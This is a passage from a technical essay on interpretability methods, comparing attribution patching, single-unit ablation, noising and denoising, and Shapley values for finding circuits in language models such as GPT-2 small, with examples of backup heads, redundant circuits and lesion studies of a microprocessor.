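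*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of plain attribution patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five units with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked seventh by ablation but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

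Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, which corrections at the unit itself do not capture. Their correction measures how fast the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. For each unit corrected, this takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Applied in five small steps, it cut the error on the Mary-and-John task from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 small and from 20% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell only from 53% to 49%.

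These savings are much smaller for groups. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a group by adding up the estimates for its members, so it always leaves out interactions between them. A better estimate needs an extra term for each pair, and Zhang and Wang calculate that the work then grows with the square of the number of units.

Attribution patching and AtP\* both fail to detect a perfect backup, because the backup's gradient is zero while the main unit is intact. They also don't do well with the partly active backups in GPT-2 small. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, a version with the layer-by-layer repair got the best score from the intact network, 0.665, and plain attribution patching got 0.650.

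### Noise and length

Searching over many groups also produces more false positives. If no heads in GPT-2 small interacted, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 515 of the 10,296 pairs and about 24,000 of the triples. Measurements of interactions also get noisier as groups grow. The interaction of a pair combines four scores and that of a triple combines eight, so each added unit would double the variance if the errors were independent.

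Researchers can reduce this noise by using the same prompts in every condition and testing only the groups they have reason to suspect of interacting. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with 1,000 pairs of prompts and 36 pairs of heads. Each pair of heads included one that helps detect the repeated name and one that passes this information on. All 36 interactions were reliably different from zero, although the smallest was 0.004.

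A more lasting problem is that someone has to read the results. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that large models have millions of neurons, too many to examine each in detail, and that researchers have no agreed way of choosing which to study. A list of pairs of neurons would be far longer. Mueller describes the same trade-off in a small model that continues numbered lists. Including units that affected only other units revealed how the model built up the idea of an increasing sequence, from detectors for single numbers to detectors for lists, but it also brought in units that responded to a particular citation format, which may have reflected the sample of text more than the behaviour. Mueller advises favouring the units that do most to shorten the explanation, and using varied data so that incidental ones drop out.

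This is a good reason to report one number per unit, or only the largest interactions, but a weaker reason to ablate one unit at a time, because a researcher can test thousands of combinations and still publish a short list.

### Are the effects close to additive?

The best defence of single-unit tests is that the effects of different units are often nearly additive, as Mueller concedes. When they are, researchers can predict the effect of a group by adding the effects of its units.

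Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a version of this assumption by patching in both directions. Noising gives one head its activation from a contrasting prompt while the model reads the original one, and denoising does the reverse. If the head's effect simply added to that of the rest of the network, the two results would be equal.

For GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary-and-John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used new names without repeating any. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation with new names was only 0.15. The gap between the two results for a head depends on how far the head's output changes, how far everything else changes, and how curved the later computation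 is. Very similar prompts keep both changes small, which keeps the gap small.

So researchers can make the effects nearly additive by choosing similar prompts, but they learn less. None of the circuit's four induction heads were in the top 26 of the single-unit ranking when the contrasting prompt only swapped the names, but all four were when no name was repeated, and one came second.

Kadu and colleagues found more direct support for additivity in one link of the circuit. They took a name mover and an earlier head that passes information to it, and tested all four combinations of original and altered outputs. Changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. A replication with 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small change, but they still treat the result as exploratory. Because they held the name mover's output fixed, the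 test shows only that later layers used that output in the same way whether or not the earlier head was altered. It does not cover changes that the earlier head would normally cause in the name mover.

Mueller replies to defenders of single-unit tests that the units these tests miss may not be a random sample. A circuit missing random units would still be roughly representative of the network, but one that always lacks the same kinds of units gives a biased account of it.

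GPT-2 small provides some evidence for this. Denoising ranks head 9.9, a name mover, first among the 144 heads, and ranks the four backups that most resemble name movers between 4th and 12th. Noising, the more common method, ranks head 9.9 in 12th place and those backups between 15th and 128th. Denoising is also biased. Its top 26 heads include only one of the nine that help detect the repeated name, while noising's top 26 include all nine. In each case, the missing heads do related jobs. This evidence comes from one circuit, but researchers understand few others well enough to check.

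### What the compromises cost

Greedy search, which Mueller suggests as a reasonable compromise, takes combinations into account without testing them all. The researcher removes a unit, keeps it out if the score holds up, and tests the next unit in the network that remains. In the five-unit network, the search removes A first, because B makes up for its loss. B is then essential, so it stays, and the search ends with B, C, D and E, which together score the full 12.

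One pass through 144 heads takes 144 tests. Retesting all the remaining heads before each removal to find the least harmful one takes 10,440, slightly more than testing every pair. The result depends on the order, since starting with B would have kept A instead, and the researcher doesn't learn that the two are interchangeable. Building a circuit up from nothing would add A and C and then stop at 10 points, because neither D nor E helps without the other. Adolfi and colleagues argue that one-at-a-time removal suits finding circuits with at least one essential unit, which would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

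Patching in both directions (noising and denoising), which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend and Mueller endorses, takes only two tests per unit. It works well when any one of several units is enough to change the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some networks, transplanting any one of several units changes the answer but ablating any one of them does not. Similarly, head 9.9 has an effect of 0.29 under noising and 2.58 under denoising.

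But if a network needs any two of three units, removing or restoring one alone has no effect, so both tests miss all three. A gap between a unit's removal and restoration effects also doesn't identify the unit's partner. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers showed such a gap, yet their effects hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. Head 10.2 showed almost no gap, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

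Using coarser units leaves fewer combinations to test. GPT-2 small has only 66 pairs of layers, and Kramár and colleagues describe a method of ablating blocks of units and then searching within the blocks that have the largest effects. Ablating a block that contained both A and B would have an effect of 6, but if they were in different blocks, ablating either block alone could have no effect. Units in the same block can also have opposing effects. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name mover, several backups and head 10.7, which makes the right name less likely, so the effect of the whole layer combines helpful and harmful effects. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradient estimates to be less reliable for larger units.

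Researchers who already know some of the important units can remove those first and test the others again, as in conditional co-ablation. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary single-unit tests, and it can correct the sign of an effect as well as its size. For example, head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact network but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. The results apply only to that choice of units to remove first. Researchers who don't know any important units have to try combinations without knowing which ones matter, as Butler and colleagues did.

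## When does a Shapley value mislead about a network?

The Shapley value reveals units that single removals miss because it includes each unit's effect in damaged networks as well as in the intact one. Most objections to it are also based on this use of damaged networks.

### Credit for idle backups

Shapley values split the credit equally between a main unit and its perfect backup, although the backup does nothing while the main unit works. Anyone who reads the values as an account of how the network produced its output will therefore credit the backup with half of what the main unit did.

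*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point with an example about beetles. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people asked why its wings are longer than another beetle's prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the credit among all three causes conflicts with this preference. The conflict is only partial, because the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which matches people's ranking. But each mutation still gets credit even though the beetle would have had long wings without it.

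A Shapley value describes what a unit can do across many damaged networks, not what it did on a particular run. Two active units that are each sufficient produce the same coalition scores as one active unit with a perfect backup: 0 with both ablated and 1 otherwise. No rule that uses only these scores, including the Shapley value, can distinguish the two cases. Removing one unit at a time gives both the main unit and its idle backup zero credit, because the score stays at 1 whichever one is removed.

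To find out which unit was active, a researcher has to look at the intact run, for example by measuring what each unit adds directly to the logit. A late unit with a high Shapley value and almost no direct contribution is probably a backup. This check works less well for early units, which mostly act through later ones. It also isn't always necessary, because someone who wants to delete parts of a network needs to know what the remaining parts could do, even if they are inactive now.

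### Many copies, little credit

If any one of k identical units is enough to add 6 points to a network's score, each has a Shapley value of 6/k. Suppose a network has ten such units and one unrelated unit worth 1 point. The identical units get 0.6 each. A researcher who removes every unit with a value below 0.8 will keep the unrelated unit and remove all ten identical ones, which lowers the score from 7 to 1.

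Single-unit effects lead to this mistake when a function has only two copies, while the Shapley value with this cut-off leads to it only when there are at least eight. But both methods have the bias Mueller warned about, since a cut-off on Shapley values also discards the most heavily copied functions first.

One remedy is to delete one unit at a time and recalculate the Shapley values after each deletion. After the first deletion, the nine remaining copies have values of 0.67 each, then eight have 0.75, and then seven have 0.86, which is above the cut-off. This preserves the function but requires a new set of estimates after every deletion. Greedy search would preserve it with less computation and keep only one copy. A researcher who already knows that the units are copies can instead treat them as one player worth 6.

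Copying a unit also changes the credit of other units. Kumar and colleagues show this for a model with two input features, A and B, and a third, C, that always equals B. Including C as a player lowers the weight on what A adds by itself from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model's predictions stay the same. They imagine two discrimination audits of such a model, where B is a sensitive feature and C is a seemingly harmless one. The audits would produce different numbers depending on whether they counted C. The same can happen with internal units when a researcher merges or splits them.

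### Networks that never run

Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley calculations feed a model impossible inputs. Suppose a model's third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third creates an example that could never occur, and the model was not trained on such cases. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on these artificial examples, so the explanations made the models look fair.

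Ablation has the same problem inside the network, and the size of the problem depends on the replacement value. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in four models. Mistral 7B and OPT 1.3B predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in hidden tokens, and ViT classifies images. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Replacement for the ablated neurons | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B | RoBERTa | ViT |
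|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Each neuron's most common value | 51.3 | 44.5 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 41.8 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Values from random input | 17.9–27.0 | 26.0–29.9 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation removes the information a neuron carried and also adds noise by pushing later layers outside their normal range. Replacing the neuron's activation with any constant removes the same information, so differences between constants should come from the noise. In the language models, values from random inputs do far more harm than constants, presumably because they also insert false information. No constant was best throughout. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons ablated, zero gave 11.2% and the most common value only 6.4%, the reverse of their order at 50%. A Shapley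 calculation includes coalitions of both sizes, so neither constant is better for all of them.

Marginal contributions can vary even more than the scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of marginal contribution under three forms of ablation. Their units were connections between heads and feed-forward blocks in five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They kept a core set of connections intact, ablated the rest, and then restored an additional set. The table shows how much restoring that set changed accuracy, in percentage points.

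| Model | Resampled ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | +12.2 | +11.5 | −11.5 |
| Pythia-160M | +30.4 | +40.1 | +12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | +45.0 | +36.1 | +0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | +51.3 | +42.7 | +0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +75.6 | +14.1 | +0.4 |

In the smallest model, the form of ablation determines whether the additional connections help or harm. In the three largest, zero ablation did so much damage elsewhere that restoring the additional connections made almost no difference. Under Ahmad and colleagues' dose account, we should expect this sort of disagreement, because each form of ablation sets the missing signal to a different, uncontrolled strength. Checking that the Shapley values add up would not expose the problem, because they always add up, even when the coalitions are unrealistic.

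Taking the replacement values from one contrasting prompt helps somewhat. With every unit replaced, the network computes roughly what it would on that prompt, so each order starts and ends close to a real run, and only the coalitions in between are mixtures. Researchers can also give more weight to coalitions near the intact network. But a function with ten copies shows up only when at least nine of them are missing, so a weighting that avoids heavily damaged networks will also miss highly redundant functions. I don't see a weighting that avoids this trade-off. At a minimum, researchers can calculate the values under two forms of ablation and rely only on the conclusions that hold under both.

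### Do objections to Shapley explanations apply to internal units?

Most critics of Shapley values address their use in assigning credit to a model's input features, often with the tool SHAP. Only some of their objections also apply to internal units.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley value can give credit to an input feature that the model doesn't use. This can happen because some methods fill in a missing feature by predicting it from the features that are present, and the unused feature may help to predict one that the model does use. Ablation doesn't fill in missing units this way, so a unit whose output nothing else in the network uses always gets a value of zero.

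Another objection is that when a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the result, whatever its size. Networks also multiply internal values, for example when an attention head weights the information it copies. Suppose two units output 2 and 12, and the score is their product, 24. Under zero ablation, removing either one leaves 0, so each gets 12. If ablation instead replaces the outputs with their averages, 1 and 4, the units get 8 and 12. These add up to 20, the difference between 24 and the score of 4 when both are replaced. The equal shares depend on the replacement value. Under zero ablation they seem reasonable to me, because the score is 0 without either unit, and doubling one output while halving the other wouldn't change what the network computes.

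Kumar and colleagues' warning about acting on Shapley values applies fully to units in a network. In their example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so x gets a credit of 2. That person might then try to raise x, but the score would fall because 2 is the maximum. Similarly, a unit's Shapley value compares its normal output with its ablated output, and does not show what would happen if a researcher amplified it.

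### The objection from logic

A separate series of papers compares Shapley values with a definition from formal logic, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables.

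*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The task is to explain the model's output when both inputs are 1.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Fixing input 1 guarantees an output of 1, so input 2 is irrelevant. SHAP's score for a set of inputs is the average output when those inputs are fixed and the others vary. That average is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with input 1 fixed, 1.25 with input 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Input 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Input 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets 0.25, all of the credit.

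The proposed cause of the misleading values has changed over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the problem only to the value function, as do Létoffé and colleagues. With the corrected value function, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) also uses, a feature gets credit for turning a set of features that does not guarantee the prediction into one that does, so input 1 gets 1 and input 2 gets 0.

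To test whether the same problem arises inside a network, we can treat the two inputs as internal units and ablate them to zero. The score is −0.5 with neither unit intact, 1 with only unit 1, 1.5 with only unit 2, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are 0.5 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, so the "irrelevant" unit still ranks first. Unit 2 is an idle backup. Ablating it has no effect while unit 1 is intact, but lowers the score by 2 once unit 1 is gone. It ranks first because the output rises above normal when only unit 2 is intact, and a higher output counts as a better score.

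The logical standard can give backups credit. If either of two units alone guarantees the output, each is a minimal set, so both are relevant and the corrected version gives each ½.

Applied to units, the corrected score would be 1 if a coalition reproduces the full network's output to within some tolerance, and 0 otherwise. That suits a researcher who wants to know which units are sufficient, but it doesn't distinguish units that help the network reach the right answer from units that hinder it. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small normally lowers the right name's logit, yet it could get positive credit under this score for keeping the output close to the full network's.

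### Several circuits for one behaviour

Shapley values are easiest to interpret if only one set of units produces the behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for more than one such set in GPT-2. They used the model's roughly 32,500 connections as units and ablated them to zero. Their search learns which connections to keep by rewarding right answers and penalising each connection kept. After finding one circuit, it also penalises reusing that circuit's connections.

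On the Mary-and-John task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both 100% accurate. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about 4% of the connections in either, which is close to what chance would produce. Twenty circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6% had only 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the number of possible circuits. Each connection contributes to a sum, many different subsets of connections give nearly the same sum, and small differences in the sum don't change which name the network predicts.

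Part of the variety comes from using a loose scoring criterion. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to give the right answer, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token.

A circuit with only three connections was also right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first feed-forward block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a strange choice, given its usual role. I suspect that without its query and key inputs, the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more. The circuit would then get the right answer through a shortcut that the full network might not rely on. Measuring the head's attention inside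 the three-connection circuit would test this.

Chen and colleagues removed every combination of these three connections from the full model.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any one of the three connections has an effect of at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing all three causes a loss of 68.8 points. If we treat the three connections as the only players and leave everything else intact, their Shapley values are 23.0, 22.9 and 22.9, which add up to the full loss. But these values would be almost the same if all three connections were necessary, as in the earlier comparison of three networks. The small effects of single removals are also puzzling, because the connections form a chain, and cutting one link should do as much harm as cutting them all. Other paths must be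 involved, and it would be good to replicate the result.

Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are active during normal operation rather than backups. I find this less convincing than their evidence that the circuits exist. Running a circuit with everything else set to zero shows what it can do, but the circuit may behave differently in the intact network. When they removed the first of the two large circuits, the remaining model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, yet the model was only 46% accurate. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it.

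Bayat Makou and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a similar observation. In their copying task, a model sees five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. It then has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

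The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Circuits for rarer words did have more connections in the four larger models, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Repeated searches with words from the same band also gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, although the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data.

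Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their methods could detect a real difference by training small transformers to either copy a word or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two jobs. In those models, the connections specific to one job did not help with the other. Their failure to find specialised circuits for rare and common words is therefore informative, at least for differences between whole components.

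The two studies differ partly because Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with as little overlap as possible, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words. In the second study, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M. The smaller set found in all five recovered between 14% and 71%. Different circuits can therefore be different selections from one redundant mechanism, so a difference in their connections does not by itself show that they work differently.

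For a fixed score and form of ablation, the Shapley value is unique, so it does not depend on which circuit a search finds. But it combines alternative circuits into one set of values. Suppose a network scores 6 if A and B are both intact or if C and D are, and 0 otherwise. Each unit gets 1.5. Keeping only A and B preserves the score of 6, while keeping only A and C gives 0, but the Shapley values are the same for both pairs. If both circuits also need a fifth unit, E, then E gets 2.8 and the others get 0.8 each. The ranking correctly puts the shared unit first, but keeping E alone gives a score of 0. To recover the two circuits, the researcher needs the interactions, which here are 6 for A, B and E, 6 for C, D and E, and −6 for all five.

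### Credit is not a mechanism

Even a correct division of credit may explain little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried common neuroscience methods on a simulated chip that engineers understand completely. The chip, the MOS 6502, has 3,510 transistors and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

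Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call this finding "grossly misleading", since it might suggest that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

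Removing transistors in combination would probably not have helped much with this score. A game needs at least 1,560 particular transistors to start, so each of those would get a Shapley value of at most about 1/1,560. If the game also needed at least one of two interchangeable transistors, each of the pair would get credit in at most one in 2.4 million orders. That credit would in principle separate backups from transistors that the games never use, which single removals cannot do, but a researcher sampling a few thousand orders would almost certainly see no difference.

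A narrower score would help more. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. If that operation were addition, removing transistors in combination could identify the ones involved, including any backups, and interactions could show which ones work together. The researcher would still not know how the chip adds. Similarly, Jonas and Kording say that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might show roughly where a function is located, but they do not regard that as understanding.

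Fakhar and Hilgetag designed their Space Invaders study partly in response to the microprocessor experiment, but they accept that a Shapley value does not show what a unit computes. They noticed the brake on node 0 and the link from node −4 because of the Shapley values, but had to record the nodes' activity to learn what these did. They found that input −1, which drives one of the agent's most common actions, tends to fall when input −4 rises, which is when the agent most needs the brake.
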